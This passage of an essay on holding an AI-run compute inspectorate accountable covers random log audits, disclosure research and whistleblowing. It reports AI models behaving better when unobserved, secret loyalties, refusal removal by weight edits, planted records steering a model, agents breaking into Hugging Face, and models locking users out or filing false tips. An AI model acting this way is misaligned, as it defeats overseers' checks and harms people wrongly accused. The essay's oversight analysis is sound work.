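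A public statement can be accurate and still mislead readers. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Only a reviewer who had read both versions could have pointed out the difference between them.

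Reviewers of the inspectorate's files should have the right to announce redactions, as METR does, and the inspectorate should have no veto. Cryptographic commitments would also help, because an unopened commitment leaves a visible gap in the log.

### Whether the system on show is the one in use

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests that regulators had designed. In these tests, a car stands on rollers and runs through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected a test from data such as the car's speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, and then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company installed such software in about 11 million cars.

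Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW generally met it. Volkswagen gave American regulators technical excuses for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

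A fingerprint of the software would not have exposed this fraud, because the car in the laboratory ran the same program as the cars on the road. It would expose the cruder practice of testing one version and releasing another. In April 2025 Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked 32nd.

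An AI enforcer might behave differently under inspection, as the Volkswagens did, without anyone having programmed it to. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Auditors who announce themselves may therefore see an enforcer's model behave better than usual. They could instead send invented site reports through the ordinary channel, with help from site owners. Past decisions are also good evidence, because the model made them before auditors had chosen which ones to examine.

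### Opening records at random

An enforcer can't arrange to look good if it doesn't know which records outsiders will see. Suppose the inspectorate has committed to all its records, and outsiders then choose 300 at random for it to open. If 1 per cent of the records are abusive, the probability that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent.

A random sample of 300 records is about as informative for a log of a million as for one of 20,000. The inspectorate has to commit to its records before the sample is drawn. If it knew beforehand which records would be checked, it could clean up those 300 and leave the rest alone. Rival states can jointly generate the random number for this draw, as they would for choosing inspection sites.

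A random sample is likely to miss rare abuses. If one record in 1,000 is abusive, a sample of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of including one. An enforcer could also dilute the sample by logging vast numbers of trivial records. Outsiders should therefore sample each kind of record separately. If a log of a million records includes 40 closures, a random sample of 300 from the whole log would probably miss all of them. Outsiders could easily examine all 40 and use random sampling for alerts and routine readings.

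The inspectorate will also refuse to open some of the chosen records. In the earlier example, where it withheld 37 files in 100, a sample of 300 would produce about 111 refusals. Every abusive file in the sample would be among them, so the public would find no abuse. Cleared overseers could solve much of this problem by reading ten of the withheld files, chosen at random, which would give them a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one abuse. If the inspectorate refused to show a file even to them, member states could treat that file as abusive. An honest inspectorate would then have a strong reason to let them see it, much as Grossman and Milgrom expected.

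A sample from the log can't include closures that the inspectorate never logged. To find those, outsiders need a list that the inspectorate doesn't control. Electricity companies know when a data centre suddenly stops drawing power. Outsiders could pick some of these shutdowns at random, ask the owners what happened, and check the log for a matching order.

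## Whether anyone can use what is disclosed

Suppose the inspectorate's records are true and complete, and one of them shows that it closed a data centre on evidence its own rules did not allow. The record does no good until someone reads it, recognises the fault and makes the inspectorate face consequences. Governments have long required companies and public bodies to publish facts about themselves, so there is evidence on how often readers do all three.

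### From disclosure to a change in behaviour

Targeted transparency is the required disclosure of specific facts, meant to change what particular readers do. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung describe it as a tool governments use when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. They give the example of a 2010 American law that requires calorie counts on menus, in the hope that both diners and restaurants will help reduce obesity.

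Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe how such a policy works as a cycle. Once a rule compels an organisation to publish something, several other things have to happen:

| Step | A restaurant with a hygiene grade | The inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| New information appears | A letter in the window | The share of closures overturned on appeal |
| Readers take it into account | Customers see the letter as they choose where to eat | Member states read the figure before voting on the budget |
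| Readers act | They eat elsewhere | They withhold money |
| The discloser notices | Takings fall | Income falls |
| The discloser responds | The kitchen gets cleaner | Officials check evidence more carefully |

Readers are unlikely to use information unless it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they make decisions, and makes sense to them. For disclosure to work, the discloser must also care about their response and be able to tell what caused it.

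The cycle can fail at any step. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. Several states made hospitals disclose errors, but most patients ignored the report cards and relied on their doctors, friends and families. Many had little choice of hospital. Labels on hazardous substances at work also achieved little, partly because workers could not easily change jobs. People subject to a global enforcer would have even less choice, since there would be no other enforcer to move to.

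Even a completed cycle can have the wrong result. When American factories had to publish how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, journalists named the "worst polluters" by total weight. This encouraged managers to reduce the weight of their releases rather than the danger they posed. Similarly, if critics judged the inspectorate by the share of its closures overturned on appeal, the inspectorate could improve that figure by making appeals harder.

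*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil 2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. Its model of a successful policy was the hygiene grades that restaurants post in their windows.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest health inspection. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the grades were displayed, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent.

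Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They found that the grades had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. This became perhaps the best-known evidence that disclosure works, and nearly 30 other places later adopted restaurant grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that illness fell because a salmonella outbreak was subsiding, not because of the grades. The outbreak, the largest in California's history, had struck the south of the state and peaked in 1994. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since then, but the original study's data began in 1995 and missed the peak. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that had not introduced grades, they found the same apparent effect.

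The original method also assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, that assumption produced an apparent drop of about a quarter in food-borne admissions. Without the assumption, the estimate was a rise of about 2 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

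Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) report in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that Jin and Leslie accepted the corrected calculation as more trustworthy, but suggested that the grades might have made restaurants safer throughout Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho think this unlikely, because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and the improvement appeared everywhere at once, when it should have come first, and been largest, in Los Angeles. The main source of the outbreak seems to have been a single egg ranch, which later began pasteurising its eggs.

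Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so customers probably responded to the grades. But without the hospital figures, it is much less certain that the kitchens became cleaner. The inspectorate's regional offices might similarly get better marks without behaving any better, particularly if the inspectorate's own staff awarded them.

### Telling voters about their politicians

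A diner who sees a restaurant's bad grade can eat elsewhere, but a citizen who learns of an enforcer's abuse is more like a voter, who can do little alone and has to judge a large organisation by a few facts.

Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, planned seven coordinated trials of whether facts about politicians in office change votes. They completed six, in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. In the two months before an election, researchers gave randomly chosen voters these facts in a leaflet, text message or video. In Benin the facts covered legislators' performance in the National Assembly, and in Brazil they covered irregularities in municipal spending. The researchers had asked most of the voters beforehand what they believed, so they knew who would find the facts better or worse than expected. They also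 agreed on their analysis in advance and promised to publish the results whatever they were.

In the combined analysis of 24,007 observations, good news raised the incumbent's share of the vote by 0.6 percentage points. Bad news raised it by 0.4 points, although the researchers had predicted a fall. Neither result was distinguishable from zero, though the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about five points. It can't rule out a loss of nearly three points from bad news, which could decide a close election. Still, the information had no discernible effect on what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort, so it is not surprising that few changed their votes.

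Three of the trials also gave some voters the information publicly instead of privately. Good news then had a large effect, driven mainly by one trial, but bad news did not. People who learn something together also know that their neighbours have learned it, which may help them act together. States deciding whether to confront an enforcer would also need to know what other states know, but these trials are weak evidence that publicity would be enough.

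### The sceptics

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that required disclosure regularly fails because too many people have to do their part. Lawmakers must ask for the right facts, organisations must provide them properly, and readers must find, understand and use them. If each of the five steps in the table succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the previous one has succeeded, the whole cycle works only 33 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>). Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure can do harm by taking the place of better regulation.

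The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that a later book by the two law professors overreaches and ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work. The professors' argument is also mainly about standard notices given to people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or an operation. It applies better to a small company that receives 400 pages of meter readings on the day the inspectorate closes its only data centre than to a government agency that reads such files every week.

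The philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a different objection in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that openness does little to prevent deception and may encourage it, because people choose their words more carefully when they know the public will see them. Inspectors whose reasons are published may learn to write bland ones and discuss the real ones by telephone. That risk is a good argument for checking an enforcer's published reasons against its actions, but it does little to justify keeping those reasons secret.

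In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way of governing algorithms. They object to the idea that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and control it. For example, outsiders who have an enforcer's weights can run the model but can't tell what it will do by reading the weights, and even if they understood it perfectly, they would not control it.

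### Experts, and who would pay them

Most readers of financial accounts rely on analysts, and most people who worry about local pollution rely on campaign groups that have ranked the factories. An enforcer's critics would similarly need people who can turn a million log entries into a finding that a minister or a newspaper reader can use.

The American law on mortgage disclosure is a promising precedent. Passed in 1975 and strengthened in 1989, it requires banks to publish figures on their lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers would study such figures, but community groups used them to build cases against particular banks and negotiate better lending. Regulators also considered the figures when a bank wanted to merge with another, and banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. Fung and colleagues rate the law as highly effective. Their 2004 paper gave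 restaurant grades the same rating because of the hospital finding, so the ratings deserve some caution, but in this case it is at least easy to see how the figures led to penalties.

Expert review is hard to fund because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. Suppose a yearly review of the inspectorate costs $10 million. Split among 5,000 sites, that is $2,000 each, which is little for an owner who fears an unjust closure. But each owner would do better to let the others pay, so the review might never happen. A compulsory levy would solve this, provided the member states collected it. If the inspectorate collected the money, it could cut funding for reviewers it disliked or reward those who found little. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, the year before the company collapsed in an accounting scandal.

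Who pays reviewers also affects what they look for. Fung and colleagues warn that a campaign group may exaggerate a danger to attract members. Reviewers funded by site owners would search hard for unfair closures but have little reason to expose an alert that the inspectorate had ignored. Someone else, such as a group of rival states, would have to pay for the search for ignored alerts.

Opening the files to anyone who asks would not guarantee public scrutiny. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* reports that businesses now make the overwhelming majority of requests under the US Freedom of Information Act, which journalists designed for their own use. The inspectorate's files might likewise be read most closely by companies studying their competitors, along with people trying to evade enforcement.

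The same essay objects to leaving everything to experts. It criticises Kroll and colleagues, who would rather have an agency prove it followed its rules than disclose everything, for not saying how the public would take part. The complaint seems fair when applied to setting the rules, but it is less persuasive when applied to checking hash functions, which most citizens would willingly leave to someone else.

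### AI as a reader

AI could make expert review of disclosed files much cheaper. A small company could ask a model to go through 400 pages overnight, find readings that contradict each other and compare the company's closure with every earlier one. The company would no longer need a technical agency's help to understand the case against it, although evaders could use the same models to search the files for weaknesses.

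Machines can help people check far more than they could read themselves. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. A person reading one line per second would need more than six months without sleep to finish it. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

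Nobody had to read the proof because Lean separates finding an argument from checking it. A fairly small program called a kernel tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed, public rules. One invalid step makes the check fail, however persuasive the rest is. People still have to confirm that the final theorem means what they think it means, but the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, using definitions that mathematicians had already written. Outsiders could check the proof themselves, so it didn't matter that it came from Anthropic's own model. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) did so in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and his computer checks confirmed the result.

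Computers can settle some questions about a closure in the same way. They can check that a record matches the published root of the log, that the inspectorate's program gives the recorded verdict on the recorded readings, and that those readings add up to more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A critic could automate all these checks, even for a million records.

Whether the closure was justified is a separate question. It depends on whether the readings were true, which logic alone can't establish, and perhaps on whether a warning would have been enough or whether the danger outweighed the harm to a hospital that kept its records at the site. An AI can offer an opinion on these questions, possibly a good one, but if another AI disagrees, no kernel can decide between them. Similarly, boyd points out that programmers can't simply build in fairness, because people have not agreed on what they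 mean by it.

The inspectorate's mandate could make more of these questions formal. If it required the inspectorate to close every unlicensed site with a run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and no other, a machine could check whether each decision followed from the reported facts, though not whether those facts were true. But evaders would then know exactly how large a run they could do without being closed, and the inspectorate would have to close the hospital's data centre too.

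For questions of judgement, outsiders can at least measure how reliable an AI reader is. They could mix invented files with known faults into the real ones and count how many it catches. Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of bad decisions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good ones. If 20 of 1,000 real decisions are bad, it will flag about 16 of them along with 98 good ones. Only about one flag in seven is right, so the model's flags alone would not justify condemning the inspectorate. But human experts would have 114 files to read instead of 1,000.

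If the inspectorate knew which model its critics used to read its files, it could also test a thousand versions of its explanation on that model in private and publish the one the model rated most convincing.

### When the enforcer and its critics share a supplier

The danger is greatest when the checking AI comes from the company that built the enforcer's AI. Suppose the inspectorate's model approves some unjust closures, and a reviewer's model misses 20 per cent of these. A second reviewer with an equally good, independent model would reduce the share that both miss to 4 per cent. If the second model has the same blind spots as the first, the share stays at 20 per cent, and their agreement makes the closures look better supported than they are. If both reviewers' models also share the blind spots of the inspectorate's model, they may miss far more than 20 per cent, because the closures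 they need to catch are the ones the inspectorate's model got wrong.

Shared blind spots could result from similar training data. A supplier could also create them deliberately, by planting the same secret loyalty in the inspectorate's model and in the models it sold to the inspectorate's critics.

This inspectorate would have power over every supplier because it licenses large training runs. A company waiting for permission to train its next model would have a strong reason not to sell one that was good at finding things that would embarrass the inspectorate. Critics should therefore use models from several companies in rival states, including some whose weights were published before the inspectorate existed, and run them on their own computers. The older models may be worse at analyzing what is disclosed, but nobody could have designed them to protect the inspectorate.

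The supplier may also hold records that critics need. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, people could request NASA's records but not those of United Space Alliance, the private contractor mainly responsible for the shuttle. The Knight Institute suggests that governments make openness a condition of their contracts with AI companies. Member states could put that condition in the inspectorate's mandate, so that the inspectorate could not hide its decisions by outsourcing them.

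### Findings without penalties

In a 2007 article on transparency and accountability, the political scientist Jonathan Fox distinguished "soft" accountability, where an institution has to answer for what it did, from "hard" accountability, where others can also punish it. Even an institution that only has to explain itself is more accountable than one that stays silent. GSDRC's *Enforcement and sanctions* concludes that open data can't make up for a lack of mechanisms to act on it.

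Most successes of targeted transparency relied on some way to penalize the discloser. Restaurants with poor grades lost customers, and banks with poor lending figures risked losing a merger. Disclosers who expect a penalty may even change before anyone reads the facts. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before they first had to disclose it. An enforcer that expects no penalty has no such reason to improve, and it can answer every question without changing what it does.

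Member states could penalize the inspectorate by withholding money as long as it needs their funding, but each would want another to go first. If ten states each pay a tenth of the budget and one withholds its share, the inspectorate loses only 10 per cent and can retaliate by sending more inspectors to that state's data centres. It would be better if the budget lapsed every year unless at least seven states voted in a secret ballot to renew it. Four dissatisfied states could then cut off the money without any of them having to act alone or openly.

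Four states that wanted to train forbidden models could do the same. To limit that danger, a failed vote might cut the budget by a fifth instead of ending it. Until the states voted again, the inspectorate might also need an outside panel's consent to close any site. This would penalize the inspectorate while keeping some protection in place.

Even this works only if the inspectorate can't replace what the states withhold. If it raised its own taxes and made its own chips, it could ignore the vote even when an abuse had been proved. The states would therefore need to control its money and supplies from the beginning, because they could not count on regaining control later.

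## Whistleblowing when AI replaces enforcement staff

Member states can cut the inspectorate's budget over an abuse only if they learn of it. A log won't show a closure that nobody recorded, and the reason an official enters for a decision may not be his real one. Outsiders have often learned such things from insiders who talked, but an enforcer run by AI might have hardly any insiders.

### What insiders know

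In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that he had helped to write for the US Defense Department. The papers included a March 1965 memo in which an assistant secretary of defence assigned 70 per cent of America's aim in the war to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keeping territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to giving the South Vietnamese a better life. The public had heard mostly about South Vietnam's freedom, and even a perfect record of every battle would not have revealed that the memo put other aims first.

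Edward Snowden's 2013 leak exposed acts as well as motives. It showed that the NSA was collecting telephone records in bulk under a secret reading of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, in a programme that no public record listed.

Insiders can also show what managers knew beforehand. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter about this from twenty members of Congress. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its written answer to an earlier congressional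 letter.

Suppose the inspectorate's director tells his deputy over lunch to find something wrong with a newspaper's data centre. The deputy orders an inspection and logs a plausible reason about electricity use. The log is intact and every cryptographic proof is valid, so only the deputy can tell outsiders what happened. She can also tell them which of a million records to open, so they don't have to rely on a random sample.

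### How often insiders are the source

Employees expose more corporate fraud than any other group, though not by much. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all the reported frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
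| News media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market | 6% |

Until Congress tightened the law in 2002, people whose job was to look for fraud found only 35 per cent of the cases. Others, such as financial analysts, revealed the rest. The official inspectors' poor result is a good argument for having many possible sources of disclosure.

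The same figures show how often employees keep quiet. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consultancy, pointed out that several employees at each of these companies must have known at least part of the fraud. In about four cases out of five, none of them exposed it. They had reason to be reluctant, since in 82 per cent of the cases where an employee whistleblower was named, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

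Financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Someone who reports a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. In health care, where companies receive a great deal of government money, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards did not increase frivolous lawsuits. An enforcer's member states could also offer rewards, as long as the states, not the enforcer, decided who received them.

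### Grimes's model of leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. In the model that Grimes (2016) set out in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, *N* people know the secret, and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in any one year, deliberately or by accident. The probability that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Grimes treats this as a steady rate, so that the probability of exposure by year *t* is

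1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>)).

To estimate *p*, he used three secrets that came out. One was the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The third was the use of unsound forensic evidence by the FBI's laboratory. Grimes assumed that each secret had a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. The NSA had about 30,000 staff and kept its secret for about six years, which gives a *p* of 4.09 in a million. The FBI laboratory, with 500 staff and the same six years, gives a *p* about 60 times higher. Over ten years, the two estimates have these results:

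| People who know | Exposure with the NSA estimate | Exposure with the FBI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 68% | Over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 2% | 68% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 11% |

PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) include complaints about flawed equations and unsupportable values. In the original paper, the probability that a secret had already come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes's restatement in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) corrects this by adding up the risk over time. The correction makes no difference when the number of people stays constant, as it does in the table.

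A bigger problem is that Grimes's sample can't include secrets that nobody has exposed. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares him to someone who judges all toupees by the ones he has noticed. Suppose the NSA's programme was one of ten like it, and the other nine are still secret. The chance of exposure within six years would then be about 10 per cent instead of 50, and a secret kept by 30,000 people would have only a 16 per cent chance of exposure over ten years.

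Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the headcounts are wrong, because most of the NSA's employees did not know about the programme. Grimes deliberately chose the high figure to keep his estimate of *p* low. If only 300 people knew, *p* would be 100 times higher, and a secret shared by 50 people would have an 18 per cent chance of coming out in ten years. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

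Hagen also doubts that a leak is enough to end an abuse. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for years. The FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public. Some plans also need to stay secret only until they have succeeded.

The percentages in the table are therefore not very reliable, but the effect of reducing the number of people who know is more certain. As long as the chance of exposure is small, it is roughly proportional to that number, so cutting the number to a hundredth cuts the chance to about a hundredth, whatever *p* is.

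### Removing the people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make such a cut possible. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or tell others about it. If AI systems that obey only the leader do this work, he no longer needs anyone's cooperation. If 5,000 people at the inspectorate could discover an abuse and obedient AI replaced all but 50 of them, the chance of a leak over ten years would fall from 18 per cent to 0.2 per cent under Grimes's lower estimate.

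Refusal matters as much as leaks, because it can stop an abuse before it happens. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But one person's refusal may achieve little. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and the troops went in.

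One could argue against Davidson and his colleagues that human staff are not much of a safeguard either. Thousands of people worked at the NSA while it collected telephone records, and for years none of them told the public. Nearly all the FBI laboratory's hair analysts gave misleading testimony. An enforcer could also choose people who believe in its mission and show each only a small part of its work.

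This reply shows that human staff are an unreliable check, but removing them could still do harm. A director with 5,000 employees can't know which of them will talk, so he has some reason not to give the order. With 50 loyal assistants he has much less reason to worry, and if AI carries out his orders, he may not need to tell even those 50.

However, a good argument for having fewer employees is that they, like cleared overseers, can leak secrets the enforcer ought to keep. If all 5,000 employees knew a cheap method of building a dangerous model, then by Grimes's lower estimate, the method would have the same 18 per cent chance of leaking. The inspectorate should therefore restrict dangerous technical details to very few people but let many see whom it is closing down and why.

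### Insiders who spoke in 2026

AI companies already use AI for much of their work, and their staff still speak out. In July 2026 about a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to back the same bill. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied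 that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

The effects were mixed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down after Coxon's resignation, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Coxon and Robinson are good evidence that some insiders will give up a job to warn people, but weaker evidence that insiders will expose a particular hidden act, because the two men mainly offered judgements about the companies. Both also had other employers to go to and a free press to talk to.

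OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, reportedly after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. They deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. According to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

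Koch and his co-authors support AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and outsiders can't tell from the published accounts whether OpenAI's reason was genuine. Either way, other employees may conclude that talking to an outside evaluator is risky. The members of Congress wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and whether he had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, but a global enforcer could ignore such a letter.

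### AI systems that refuse or report

If the inspectorate's staff are AI models, its designers could train them to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse any order that would help someone seize power. The designers could also let the models report such orders to outsiders.

Some models have tried to report wrongdoing without being asked. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant in a fictional company, with access to email and instructions to take initiative. When it found evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as falsified drug trial results, it frequently took drastic action, which could include writing to regulators and journalists or locking users out of their systems.

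*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested whistleblowing in a wider range of staged cases. The rate varied greatly between model families. It rose when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the model had a more complicated task, more tools or a detailed workflow to follow. An enforcer might therefore be able to suppress whistleblowing just by giving its models more detailed procedures.

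Models also make accusations without good reason. When Anthropic released an automated auditing tool called Petri in October 2025, it reported that some models had tried to expose plainly harmless conduct, such as a company putting clean water into the sea. They may have been responding more to a resemblance to familiar scandals than to any actual harm.

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 was a different kind of failure, because the model wasn't trying to expose anyone and had nothing to expose. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police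 on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

One false tip did little damage, but an AI enforcer would make far more decisions than human staff did. If its models reported all ten abuses among a million decisions, but also wrongly reported one in every thousand honest decisions, only about one report in a hundred would be correct. The recipients would need a quick way to reject false reports, or they would soon ignore them all.

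Another weakness is that copies of a model are not independent. Among 5,000 human employees, a few may object to an order that the others accept, but 5,000 copies of one model given the same order and information will probably all react in much the same way. The director can also rehearse with a private copy, which he can't do with a human deputy because he can't erase her memory of the conversation. He can describe the planned abuse to the copy, see whether it objects, and rewrite the order until it doesn't.

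Whoever controls a model's weights can also remove its refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models and found that erasing one pattern in their internal activity largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Outsiders would notice such a change only if they could check which weights the enforcer was running. A model with a secret loyalty would be worse, because it could report everyone's abuses except those of the faction it served.

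Evaders could also exploit a model's readiness to refuse illegitimate orders. The owner of a forbidden training run might plant a message in the site's records stating that corrupt officials had forged the closure order. If the model accepted the message as true, it would refuse to close the site.

Refusing is safer than reporting. A mistaken refusal delays one closure until a person reviews the order, whereas a mistaken report may accuse an innocent official or reveal a secret. The inspectorate's model could refuse orders that appear unlawful and pass them to a fixed list of human overseers, without having general access to email or the web. States could test whether it does this by sending it invented unlawful orders through the ordinary channel. They should also have to approve any change to the model's weights or instructions, since a director who could retrain it without their approval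 could train it to stop refusing.

### Posts that people must fill

The inspectorate's mandate could require people in certain posts even if AI could do the work more cheaply. By Grimes's formula, about 300 people would have to know of an abuse for chance leaks to be 50% likely to expose it within ten years under his higher estimate of *p*, and about 17,600 under his lower one. It makes more sense to put fewer people where they can stop an abuse or are certain to see it.

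The final order is one such place. If every closure needed the signatures of two people from rival states, the director would have to deceive or recruit both. With 40 closures a year, they would have time to read the evidence for each, but if they had to approve 5,000 site verdicts a day, they would soon sign without reading. Like cleared overseers, they would need the original meter readings as well as a summary, and they should be able to talk to the site's owner.

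Rotating staff makes it harder to keep a secret. Suppose 50 people hold these posts for two years each, and each new group learns of the same continuing abuse. After ten years, 250 people have known about it, and those who have left can still talk. Under Grimes's higher estimate, using his corrected method, rotation raises the chance of exposure over the decade from 11 per cent to 30 per cent. Former staff may also speak more freely, unless they have signed an agreement not to.

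In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An enforcer's mandate should make such agreements void from the start.

### Whistleblower law and its limits

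American law gives AI workers only patchy protection. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it doesn't cover private employees. To be protected, they generally have to report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and an alarming AI model may not break any law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the danger standard to AI companies. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protection, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In mid-September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) still listed whistleblower protection among the measures deserving Congress's attention.

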